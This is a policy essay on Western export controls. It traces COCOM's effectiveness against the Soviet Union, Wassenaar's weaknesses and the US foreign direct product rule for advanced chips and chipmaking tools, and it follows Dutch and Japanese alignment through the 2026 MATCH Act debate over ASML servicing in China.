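The best evidence on what the Soviet Union obtained came from a KGB engineer, code-named Farewell, who gave French intelligence documents that included the Soviet government's lists of the Western technology it wanted. Drawing on this material, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reported that Soviet agencies acquired 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents a year. More than 5,000 military research projects a year benefited in the early 1980s.

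According to Lind and Mastanduno, the Defense Department calculated from the Farewell documents that the American lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Other official estimates are hard to reconcile with this:

| Estimate | What it covered | American or Western lead |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export controls, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
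| US intelligence estimate, 1983 | Technology for future weapons | About 5 years, and up to 15 in some computing |
| CIA, March 1985 | General-purpose computers | From 3 years to more than 10 |
| Defense Department, using Farewell | Microelectronics | 10–12 years, falling to 4–6 |

The 1983 figures come from the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, and the 1985 figures from its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), which predicted that the lead in computers would grow during the rest of the decade. If Mountain was right about 1978, a lead of 10–12 years a little earlier is implausible, so the estimates probably measured different things. The Defense Department was also campaigning for tighter controls. The Farewell documents are good evidence that the Soviet Union acquired a great deal, but how many years it gained is much less certain.

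The documents also contain some evidence that the embargo worked. In the early 1980s Soviet agencies issued more than 3,500 requests a year for specific Western items and satisfied only about a third of them. Export controls cannot explain every failure, but they must have made many items harder to get.

A gap remained despite this acquisition, and the main dispute is over why. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet trade in technology, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on the Soviet military. Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on the Soviet economy, in which factory managers had quotas to meet and installing new technology interrupted production. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that copying Western chips kept the Soviet Union behind, because the West had moved on by the time a copy was ready.

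Hanson's study of the chemical industry helps separate the two explanations, because the Soviet Union could buy much of that industry's equipment openly, yet Soviet plants still depended on Western suppliers. In one plant, managers made the British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. The Soviets also used smuggled computers poorly. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

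Even the Defense Department's paper called the main reasons for Soviet dependence on Western technology "endemic" to the Soviet system. The Soviet economy therefore probably explains most of the gap. But its weakness also made the embargo more effective, because a country that cannot develop the technology it buys must keep buying newer models, and an embargo can block each new purchase.

### Why Wassenaar could not replace COCOM

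COCOM depended on its members agreeing about who the enemy was. As the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, the members began to relax the rules. In June 1990 they agreed to replace the industrial list with a "core list" and to treat Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland more favourably. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the members dissolved COCOM in 1994. Western governments wanted Russia's cooperation against the spread of weapons to countries such as Iran and North Korea, so keeping an embargo group aimed at Russia would have made little sense.

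The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996 with Russia as a member. It kept the idea of common lists but named no target countries, and it dropped most of the rules that had made COCOM an embargo.

| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a listed item | Embargoed items needed every member's approval | Each government decides for itself |
| Meetings | Weekly on exceptions | One decision-making meeting a year |
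| Russia's position | Target | Member with a veto over the lists |

Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are on the Wassenaar list, but the listing does not oblige any member to refuse a sale to China, which is neither a member nor an agreed target. Members report some sales to each other, and Russia has used this exchange to gather intelligence, according to Lind and Mastanduno.

Reinsch wrote in his CSIS commentary that Russian membership had made consensus on anything "virtually impossible". Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member. Reinsch thinks other members would oppose an expulsion and the group might lose three or four members instead of one. Restoring COCOM's veto over sales would not help either, since Russia could use its own veto to block Western exports.

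### Lind and Mastanduno's three lessons

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from COCOM for the American controls on China. The first is that export controls tend to grow even when governments mean to keep them narrow. Civilian technology contributes to military power, so there is always an argument for controlling more of it. In 1976 the Pentagon task force behind the Bucy Report recommended controlling design and manufacturing know-how instead of finished products. It argued that even ordinary commercial computers should be controlled because they increased the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to use advanced technology. Governments add more items during crises, and politicians gain by accusing officials of being too lenient. Broader controls are harder to enforce and give allies more reason to defect.

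COCOM's common list had about half as many items in 1976 as in 1952, although the number of items is only a rough measure of how much trade a list covers. The allies could veto additions, and they resisted when Washington tried to use COCOM to punish Soviet behaviour. After Poland imposed martial law, for example, the United States proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the list, and the allies objected. The United States could still extend its own controls without their agreement.

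The second lesson is that a determined buyer finds ways round an embargo. The KGB had about 1,000 officers collecting foreign technology by the early 1980s, and it used bribes and dummy companies as well as legal purchases. Lind and Mastanduno expect China to do better than the Soviet Union because Chinese companies are much more capable of using and improving what they obtain.

The third lesson is that controls divide allies. COCOM's members quarrelled over exceptions, enforcement and above all American jurisdiction, even though they met regularly, shared a military enemy close to many of their borders, and did at most 10 per cent of their trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. China is a less immediate threat to most American allies and a far more important customer, so Lind and Mastanduno expect worse quarrels over controls on China and oppose proposals to revive COCOM.

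Others judge the same record more favourably. Marks says export controls played a critical part in the West's victory, although he accepts that the Soviet bloc's isolation made them easier to enforce. Galeev and Sastry describe smuggling but still write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". While COCOM still existed, the National Academies' panel called it "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect".

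Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides using different standards. COCOM did not prevent the Soviet Union from matching the West in many weapons, or from obtaining a great deal of controlled technology. If the aim was to make Soviet progress slower and more expensive, it probably succeeded to some degree. A consultant to the panel estimated that export controls also cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, and much of that came from additional controls that the United States imposed on its own.

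## How the foreign direct product rule reaches goods made abroad

In the pipeline dispute of 1982, the United States claimed control over European turbines partly because their makers had signed contracts to use American technology. Its current rules don't require such a contract. A Taiwanese company that makes a chip to a Chinese design, with no American parts, may still need a US licence to deliver it because one of the machines in its factory was made using American technology.

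The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) is the legal basis for applying these controls to goods made abroad. It has grown from one provision to 11, according to *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for Japanese exporters. All 11 are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces.

### Production and destination

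The rule covers a foreign-made good only if the good meets two tests, one about its production and one about its destination.

A good can meet the production test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* in two ways. It can be the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, meaning it was made directly with them. Or it can be made in a plant that is itself a direct product of American technology, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

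This second way is much broader. Suppose an American company designs an etching machine and a partner builds it in Malaysia. A South Korean factory buys the machine and etches chips that Korean engineers designed. The chips meet the production test because the machine is a direct product of American technology, even though it was built in Malaysia. As Hamamoto points out, even a Japanese toolmaker's own machine can count as a direct product if American technology went into it.

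The destination test depends on the version of the rule. Some versions name countries, and others name organisations that are barred from being the buyer, the middleman or the final user. The rule usually applies only if the seller knows about the destination, but "knowledge" includes having reason to know, so not asking is risky.

A good that meets both tests is subject to American regulations, but this alone does not ban its sale. The seller must then check whether the regulations require a licence for that good and that customer.

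### From military goods to Huawei

In *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, Teter writes that for decades after 1959 the rule covered military items and satellites "without significant controversy". Teter leaves out the pipeline dispute, but the standing rule was narrow and applied only to certain kinds of goods, based on certain technology and bound for certain destinations.

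In May 2020 the first Trump administration added a version of the rule for Huawei and greatly expanded it that August. This version covers goods of any kind, including those on no control list. The seller needs a licence if specified American technology or equipment produced the item and Huawei or one of its listed affiliates takes part in the deal. The rule also applies to unfinished goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its guidance that a company selling wafers to another chipmaker needs a licence if it knows that Huawei is a party to the later sale of the finished chips.

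The Huawei version became a model for later versions of the rule. In February 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) moved the scattered rules into a single section, and later that month it announced versions for Russia less than 24 hours after Russian forces invaded Ukraine. In October it used the Huawei approach against Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

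The October 2022 package also included rules for powerful chips and for supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the package by citing China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. An ordinary control on shipments from the United States would not have covered many of these chips, since most are made abroad.

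The table below simplifies the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) and adds dates and numbers from Hamamoto. In every row, the goods must also meet the production test.

| Version | Goods covered | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| National security, long-standing | Goods that the US controls for national security reasons | China, Russia, Iran and others |
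| Huawei, 2020 | Any good | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Russia and Belarus, 2022 | Anything on the US control list, and some other goods | Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea |
| Advanced computing, October 2022 | Powerful chips and computers | China and Macau at first |
| Supercomputers, October 2022 | Any good | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Listed computing organisations, October 2022 | Any good | 28 organisations in China at first |
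| Chipmaking equipment, December 2024 | Specified machines and parts | China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and 16 listed organisations at first |

Since November 2023, the advanced computing version of the rule has covered more countries, and companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. A Chinese firm therefore can't avoid the rule by taking delivery in Malaysia. The rule's text has named every country since January 2025, but Hamamoto reports that the bureau enforces only the earlier, narrower scope.

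### An AI accelerator from a foreign foundry

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders an AI accelerator from a foundry in Taiwan that uses some American machines. Delivery to China meets the destination test, so whether the rule applies depends on the production test. The chip meets that test if it is powerful enough to be on the control list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula for total processing performance (TPP):

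TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, which explains the 2 in the TPP formula. A chip that can do 200 trillion multiply-accumulates per second with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400. It may be twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which also gives 2 × 400 × 8 = 6,400. If the results differ, the highest counts. Faster speeds that the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data don't count, even if the maker advertises them.

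A data-centre chip is on the list if its TPP is at least 4,800, so this one needs a licence. A slower chip is also on the list if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. Without this second threshold, a buyer could wire together several small, efficient chips that each fell just below 4,800. A lower category covers less dense chips, which may qualify for an exception to the licence requirement.

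The customer might try to redesign the chip to avoid the controls:

| Design | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,400 | 800 | 8.0 | Main category |
| Slower | 4,000 | 600 | 6.7 | Main category, because of density |
| Slower and spread out | 4,000 | 800 | 5.0 | Lower category |
| Much slower | 2,000 | 700 | 2.9 | Below both categories |

At a TPP of 4,000, the customer would have to spread the circuits over more than 2,500 square millimetres to avoid both categories, which would make a fairly slow chip very expensive to build.

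The foundry may not know the chip's real performance, because its contract may forbid it to study the design and the customer may lie. In January 2025 the bureau therefore told foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process belongs in the main category. A foundry can overcome this presumption by doing the packaging itself outside China and attesting that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It can roughly estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If that number is 100 million, the original design could have up to 80 billion transistors, so the presumption stands. Data sheets from approved or authorised designers can also overcome it, but a Chinese designer can't qualify as authorised.

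If the foundry applies for a licence, it will probably fail. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review applications for some chips with a TPP below 21,000 case by case, but only if the chips are exported from the United States. They still apply a presumption of denial to direct shipments from abroad. They might therefore approve Nvidia's H200 while refusing the Taiwanese chip, which is considerably less powerful. This is hard to explain on security grounds alone, although the policy also requires an American laboratory to test the chips before export, and the government has no such check on direct shipments from a foundry.

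### A machine with American parts

The de minimis rule instead covers a foreign-made good if controlled American content exceeds a set share of the good's value. Content is controlled if it would need a licence when an American firm shipped it to the same destination, so ordinary screws and cables usually don't count. The same machine can therefore have a higher share of controlled content when it is sent to China than to Germany.

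Hamamoto puts the threshold at 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. For some chipmaking equipment it is now zero. The table applies each threshold to a $10 million machine.

| Controlled US parts | Share of value | 25% threshold | 10% threshold | Zero threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 million | 18% | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| $900,000 | 9% | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
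| One $20 chip | 0.0002% | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| None | 0% | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A manufacturer facing the 10 per cent threshold could replace half of the $1.8 million in parts and sell freely, but at the zero threshold it would have to replace all of them.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised its controls on chipmaking equipment and set a zero de minimis threshold for some lithography machines used to make advanced chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) extended the zero threshold in December 2024 to specified chipmaking machines that contain a controlled American chip and are going to China or certain listed organisations.

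The same package extended the foreign direct product rule to specified machines that contain a chip made anywhere, if American technology went into the equipment that produced the chip. The rule can cover even the machine in the last row of the table. The bureau said it could presume from its supply-chain data that every chip in the world meets this condition. A seller who finds a chip in the machine must treat it as a warning sign and investigate before shipping. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) summarised the provision as applying to equipment with any integrated circuit, "regardless of where it is manufactured".

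Modern chipmaking machines need chips to run, so the rule could cover almost all of them, but the bureau exempted most sales by firms in 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The rule has more effect on a Japanese firm's factory in Southeast Asia than on its factory in Japan, and Hamamoto advises each company to check every shipping location against its headquarters' location.

### Why firms obey

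Seagate, a hard disk drive maker incorporated in Ireland, is the best-known example of a firm penalised for breaking the rule. According to Teter, it coated the surfaces of its disks with machines in Singapore. It could send the machines there without a licence, and the drives were ordinary commercial goods. But the drives met the production test because specified American technology had gone into the machines, and Seagate sold the drives to Huawei. In 2023 it settled for $300 million, the largest stand-alone administrative penalty in the bureau's history. Wilful violations can also carry up to 20 years in prison.

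A large chipmaker could survive a fine of that size. Losing American supplies would be more serious, because its factories need spare parts, software updates and new machines. Dresser France lost its American supplies in 1982, but its own government had ordered it to deliver. To serve one customer, a chipmaker today would have to give up suppliers it can't easily replace.

A foundry also can't move the order to a production line outside the rule if the bureau's presumption about American tools is right. To create such a line, it would have to replace every essential machine made with the specified American technology, including its test equipment.

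Companies also check each other's compliance. The bureau publishes a model certificate in which a supplier states whether its goods could fall under the rule. The certificate is optional, but Hamamoto reports that some customers ask for one. Some firms stop sales that they could legally make. American officials get some compliance without investigating anyone, but the rule also blocks some trade that they never meant to forbid.

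Teter notes, however, that a factory that needs no more American technology and has no property within American reach could ignore the rule unless its own government helped to enforce it.

### The case for the rule

Speed is the most obvious advantage. The 2018 law behind the controls lets the bureau issue them without first publishing a proposal for comment. The December 2024 rule took effect three days before its official publication, and companies had to comply with most of it by the end of the month. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took until 1992 to control dual-use goods, and a government can't wait that long when a new generation of chips may appear every year or two.

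No other country can veto a foreign direct product rule. Russia can hold up changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, but it could not stop the United States from writing a rule aimed at Russia. An ally that sells a great deal to China also cannot block a rule aimed at China.

The strongest argument for the rule is that it limits backfill, in which foreign suppliers make the sales that American firms are barred from making. In 2024 the bureau found that Chinese chipmakers were still buying foreign equipment made with American technology, or with components that depended on it. A control on American exports alone would have cost American toolmakers those sales without keeping the machines out of China. The bureau argued that it was only holding foreign-made machines to the limits that already applied to American ones. In the earlier example of three suppliers, country C could weaken A's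 penalty by finding other sources of parts, but this is much harder when almost every source uses A's machines.

The rule can also be narrow. The advanced computing version covers powerful chips and does not affect most of the chip trade. A ban on all American exports to China would be simpler, but it would do far more damage to ordinary business.

Assessing its own rule, the bureau says the October 2022 controls significantly reduced China's ability to make advanced AI chips at home, though it also reports "persistent efforts" at evasion. The December 2024 rule includes a sensible concession on backfill, where a listed chip plant could buy a foreign machine that does the same job and is outside the controls. In those cases, officials consider the licence application case by case.

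### The objections in international law

In 1982 the European Community objected that Washington was regulating foreigners outside its territory, and the same objection applies to the current rules. The United States now answers it mainly with the "protective principle", which lets a state regulate some foreign conduct that threatens its security. Trade treaties have similar exceptions. The main world trade agreement, for example, lets a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests.

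Teter accepts that these exceptions cover a ban on selling military goods to a foreign army, and probably controls on specific dangerous items. She objects to the versions of the rule tied to the Entity List, which can cover harmless goods if a listed company is the buyer. International courts rarely question a government's view of its own security, but they can require good faith. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel said members may not escape their obligations by relabelling trade interests as security interests.

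She gives two reasons to doubt American good faith. One is poor targeting. In September 2025 the Trump administration issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The rule would cover a company if fifty listed firms each owned 1 per cent and a British investor owned the rest, even though no listed firm controlled it. It would not cover a company in which one listed firm owned 49 per cent and thousands of small shareholders owned the rest, although that firm would probably have far more influence.

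The other reason is that the administration suspended the Affiliates Rule within weeks, in return for China pausing restrictions on rare earth exports. Teter argues that a government would not trade away a measure it thought vital to security. This is her best evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because weapons makers also need rare earths and the United States may have exchanged one security interest for another.

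Some of her other examples overstate the rules' reach. She says none of the Entity List versions limits the kind of good, but the bureau's summary confines the December 2024 version to chipmaking equipment. She also suggests that the rules could stop a French firm from selling a robot vacuum cleaner to a listed Chinese company because the cleaner contains chips. According to the summary, only the chipmaking equipment versions cover a good because of a chip it contains, so the vacuum cleaner would probably be covered only if the French factory itself used the relevant American technology or equipment. The Seagate case supports her argument better, because the government actually penalised sales of an ordinary consumer technology.

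### American law and the missing court cases

The 2018 Export Control Reform Act lets the president control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Teter argues that Congress did not mean to enlarge that jurisdiction, and that the bureau can't do so by regulation. Under an 1804 Supreme Court decision, judges should avoid reading a statute in a way that violates international law if another reading is possible. Under the Act, unilateral controls should also be limited to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests, and Teter doubts that a ban on consumer goods for hundreds of companies is limited enough.

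Congress, however, has not objected to the basic idea. In 2024 it wrote a version of the rule for Iran into law, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted when it changed its regulations to match. Teter's side could reply that Congress can explicitly authorise this kind of reach and has done so only for Iran. But the 2018 Act also applies to foreign persons, and the executive branch had used direct product rules for decades before the Act passed. An American court would probably uphold at least the versions aimed at advanced chips.

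Few cases are likely to get that far, because foreign governments have almost nowhere to bring them. The United States withdrew its general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. A country could win before a WTO panel, but the United States could suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges because Washington has blocked their appointment. American law also bars companies from suing a federal agency for breaking WTO agreements.

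Companies face high barriers in American courts too. The 2018 Act excludes most ordinary challenges to the bureau's decisions, so a company would have to show that the bureau had plainly exceeded its powers. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against FedEx and compared such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate long throw in American football. The same court read the Act broadly that year when a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List. Teter thinks a court could treat economic controls differently, because the textile case concerned human rights, but she calls a successful challenge a long shot.

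A company can ask a court to review a penalty only after the bureau has imposed it. Seagate settled. A chipmaker that depends on American tools has a further reason not to sue, because the bureau also decides its licence applications.

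## How Washington has brought allies into line

Allied governments can do little about the foreign direct product rule in court, but they can bargain over it, and the United States has reason to bargain too. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* reports that soon after the United States issued the October 2022 controls, an American official told Reuters the controls would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join. The Netherlands and Japan mattered most, because their companies make tools that Chinese chipmakers could buy in place of American ones.

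The Wassenaar Arrangement could not supply a common rule. Adding an item to its lists can take up to three years even in favourable conditions, and Russia can veto any addition. Washington therefore negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

### The 2023 understandings

By February 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had reportedly made a deal, though they did not publish its terms. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March, and each then put controls into its own law.

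Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, under a foreign trade act from 1949. The Dutch issued a regulation in June, effective in September, that required licences for more types of advanced chipmaking machines. Because the European Union can't order its members to control chip technology, the Netherlands relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control extra goods for reasons of public security or human rights. ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China, so the main change for the company was that some of its older DUV machines now needed a licence.

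Neither government named China. Export law in both countries grew out of the supplier groups, whose members agree on which goods to control, not which countries to target, and Wassenaar's founding document says the arrangement will not be directed against any state. Both governments also had reason not to provoke Beijing. Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, had warned that Dutch cooperation with Washington "will not be without consequences".

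An export rule that names no target gives licensing officials a lot of discretion. The United States generally applies a presumption of denial to sales of controlled chips to China, so its licence requirement is close to a ban. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply such a presumption to its chipmaking tools.

The deal also left gaps. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the US Commerce Department, described three of them to a Senate committee in February 2023:

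- Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese plants make advanced chips, while Americans needed a licence even if the tools contained nothing American.
- Neither country would restrict named Chinese companies, as the Entity List does.
- Neither would specifically control supplies to Chinese firms that make chipmaking tools.

### Which powers the allies have

Some of these gaps exist because allied governments lack the necessary laws. The table simplifies CSIS's survey, which dates from early 2025.

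| Power | United States | Netherlands and Germany | Japan | South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control extra goods without waiting for a supplier group | Yes | Yes, under Article 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict named foreign companies | Yes | Only through sanctions | Only over weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Yes, but less broadly than the US |
| Restrict unlisted goods because of their use | Yes, including advanced chipmaking | Weapons and military uses, possibly more | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses |
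| Restrict what citizens do to help foreign projects | Yes, including advanced chipmaking in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Only for weapons of mass destruction | The same, but other laws restrict help to China's chip industry |
| Control goods made abroad | Yes | No real equivalent | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

Japan's lack of the power in the last row has already weakened one of its export controls. In July 2019 it began to require individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal and defeated much of the control's purpose. A toolmaker could try to avoid the 2023 controls in the same way, by shipping from a factory in a third country, but the American rule covers many of those shipments.

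A lack of legal powers doesn't fully explain the allies' delay, however. Japan and the Netherlands acted in 2023 under laws they already had, and Japan's was more than 70 years old. CSIS leaves open whether the delay came from weak political will in the two countries or from poor American diplomacy.

### What China bought in the meantime

Japan's controls took effect about nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls about eleven months after. Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy equipment. The Financial Times found in Chinese customs data that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

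The increase was $2.1 billion, or 72 per cent, in two months. Stockpiling likely caused much of it, since the surge came just before the Japanese controls started and a few weeks before the Dutch ones. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because Chinese firms were also building plants for older kinds of chips, which the October 2022 controls did not target. The machines last for many years, so controls that start late do not undo the purchases.

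### Exemption as a reward

The United States has since written its rules to reward allies that adopt their own controls. In October 2023 it set a zero de minimis threshold for some lithography machines, but exempted those that the exporting country had put on its own control list. In September 2024 the Dutch government began to require licences for two ASML models that the American rule covered. ASML then needed permission from the Dutch government, rather than the American one, to sell them to China.

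The December 2024 package used the same method on a larger scale. It mostly exempted firms from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea. Washington could therefore restrict South Korean chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor, even when shipped from South Korea. South Korea might earn an exemption later if it adopted equivalent controls.

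An ally that matches the American controls thus decides on its own companies' licences, which American officials would otherwise decide. In the earlier example of three suppliers, this is like a penalty that A drops as soon as C passes a law against selling. A loses little by this, and C's government can tell its public that it is applying its own policy.

Washington has not required allies to match its controls exactly. The Netherlands and Japan received their exemptions even though their controls were narrower than the American ones. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States usually tightened its rules first and then gave the two countries time to follow.

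### Waivers for Korean and Taiwanese factories

South Korean and Taiwanese companies needed a different kind of concession, because they were also buyers of American tools. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and TSMC makes logic chips there. Without permission to import the tools, these factories would gradually have become obsolete, and a policy aimed at Chinese firms would have hurt two close partners.

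In October 2022 the United States gave the three companies permission for one year. A year later it made the permission open-ended for Samsung and SK Hynix. The second Trump administration withdrew the open-ended permission at the end of 2025 and replaced it with one-year approvals. The factories can keep running, but their owners have to seek approval again each year. Japan moved in the opposite direction in the 1980s, when it won advance consent for reprocessing in place of short-term approvals.

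### What the MATCH Act would require

Many members of Congress think Washington has been too patient. In April 2026, senators and representatives from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It would set a deadline for allies and require the Commerce Department to act against those that missed it.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as its sponsors introduced it, would work in these steps:

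1. American diplomats start talks with allied suppliers immediately, and within 60 days officials list the tools and the Chinese plants to be controlled.
2. By day 150, officials certify for each ally either that it has adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security.
3. If an ally is already taking concrete steps, officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
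4. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must control the ally's tools itself, either directly or by restricting essential parts.
5. The department may lift these controls once the ally catches up, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has seriously weakened its own.

The Netherlands would find the fourth step hard to resist. ASML makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego, so the United States could hold up the machines by restricting that one part.

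The list would have to include every immersion lithography machine. These DUV machines put a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon, which lets them print finer patterns. Chinese chipmakers rely on them for their most advanced chips because they can't buy EUV machines. The ban on new sales would cover all of China, not only plants that make advanced chips. It would exempt existing plants owned by companies based outside the countries of concern, so Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could keep buying machines for their plants there.

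The Senate text also names several etching and deposition tools, which carve away material or add thin layers of it, and includes all equipment that already needs a licence for export to a country of concern. For other tools, the test is whether China and the other countries of concern can make enough to meet 75 per cent of their combined demand, at a quality that would make chipmakers elsewhere just as happy to use them as the market leader's. This is a sensible test for backfill, because a control does little good once the buyer has its own supplier. China is still far from passing it in lithography.

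The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version in April by 36 votes to 8. The table compares the Senate bill with the text the committee considered, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
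| Servicing tools in restricted Chinese plants | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The Tom's Hardware article *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment also removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve very deep, narrow holes at low temperatures.

Neither deadline would be much quicker than the voluntary process of 2022 and 2023. Including extensions, the Senate version allows 240 days (about eight months) and the House version 300 days (about ten months). Chinese buyers would again know months in advance which machines they were about to lose, and could stockpile them. Both versions would require officials to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling before they extended the deadline. An ally could prevent it by refusing licences during the talks, but only for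 machines that it already controls.

### Why servicing is the sharpest dispute

The MATCH Act would affect machines already in China as well as those not yet shipped, which are the usual subject of export controls. A consultancy cited in Faisal (2026), *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, estimates that Chinese plants have about 343 ASML immersion machines. The machines need regular repairs, parts and software updates. Both versions of the bill define servicing broadly enough to include training and remote advice.

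A strict servicing rule would partly make up for the slow negotiations of 2023, which gave chipmakers time to stockpile machines. Those machines would still run, but they would break down more often and produce fewer good chips. The rule would also go much further than a limit on new sales, because it would interfere with contracts for equipment that customers had bought legally.

The ASML division that looks after installed machines earned about €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 28 per cent of the company's sales. This figure covers customers everywhere.

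Negotiators in Congress have since softened this part. Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that ASML and other companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, but would not face an outright ban. Allies would still have 150 days to comply. The compromise therefore combines the Senate's shorter deadline with something close to the House's approach to servicing.

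How much this helps ASML depends on how Washington handles the licences. Some observers expect it to grant many, because a sharp fall in Chinese chip output could raise prices worldwide. Even then, American officials would decide whether a Dutch engineer may repair a Dutch machine, and they could change their minds whenever relations with China worsened.

### A place in the defence bill

The MATCH Act is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers often add measures to it that might not pass alone, since few members will vote against the whole bill over one provision.

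By mid-July, senior senators had agreed to put the MATCH Act and two other chip bills in the Senate's package of amendments to the defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report published by Senator Jim Banks's office. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed the defence bill by mid-October, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

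Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, and Politico considered his endorsement significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill by 4 December. Darroch wrote on 7 December in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) that Congress would vote later that month.

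An ally subject to another country's national rule is also exposed to that country's domestic politics. Some of the bill's momentum has little to do with chipmaking tools. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, writes that support grew after press reports linked Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China.

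### The Dutch campaign against the bill

Dutch ministers began lobbying in Washington months before the November debate. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was there on the cabinet's second visit in a short time, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, hoping to show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML did not need further restrictions.

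That did not stop the bill. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He thought they might prevent ASML from doing any business in China. *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that he considered the bill much more likely to pass now that it was linked to the defence bill. His main priority was to undo that link.

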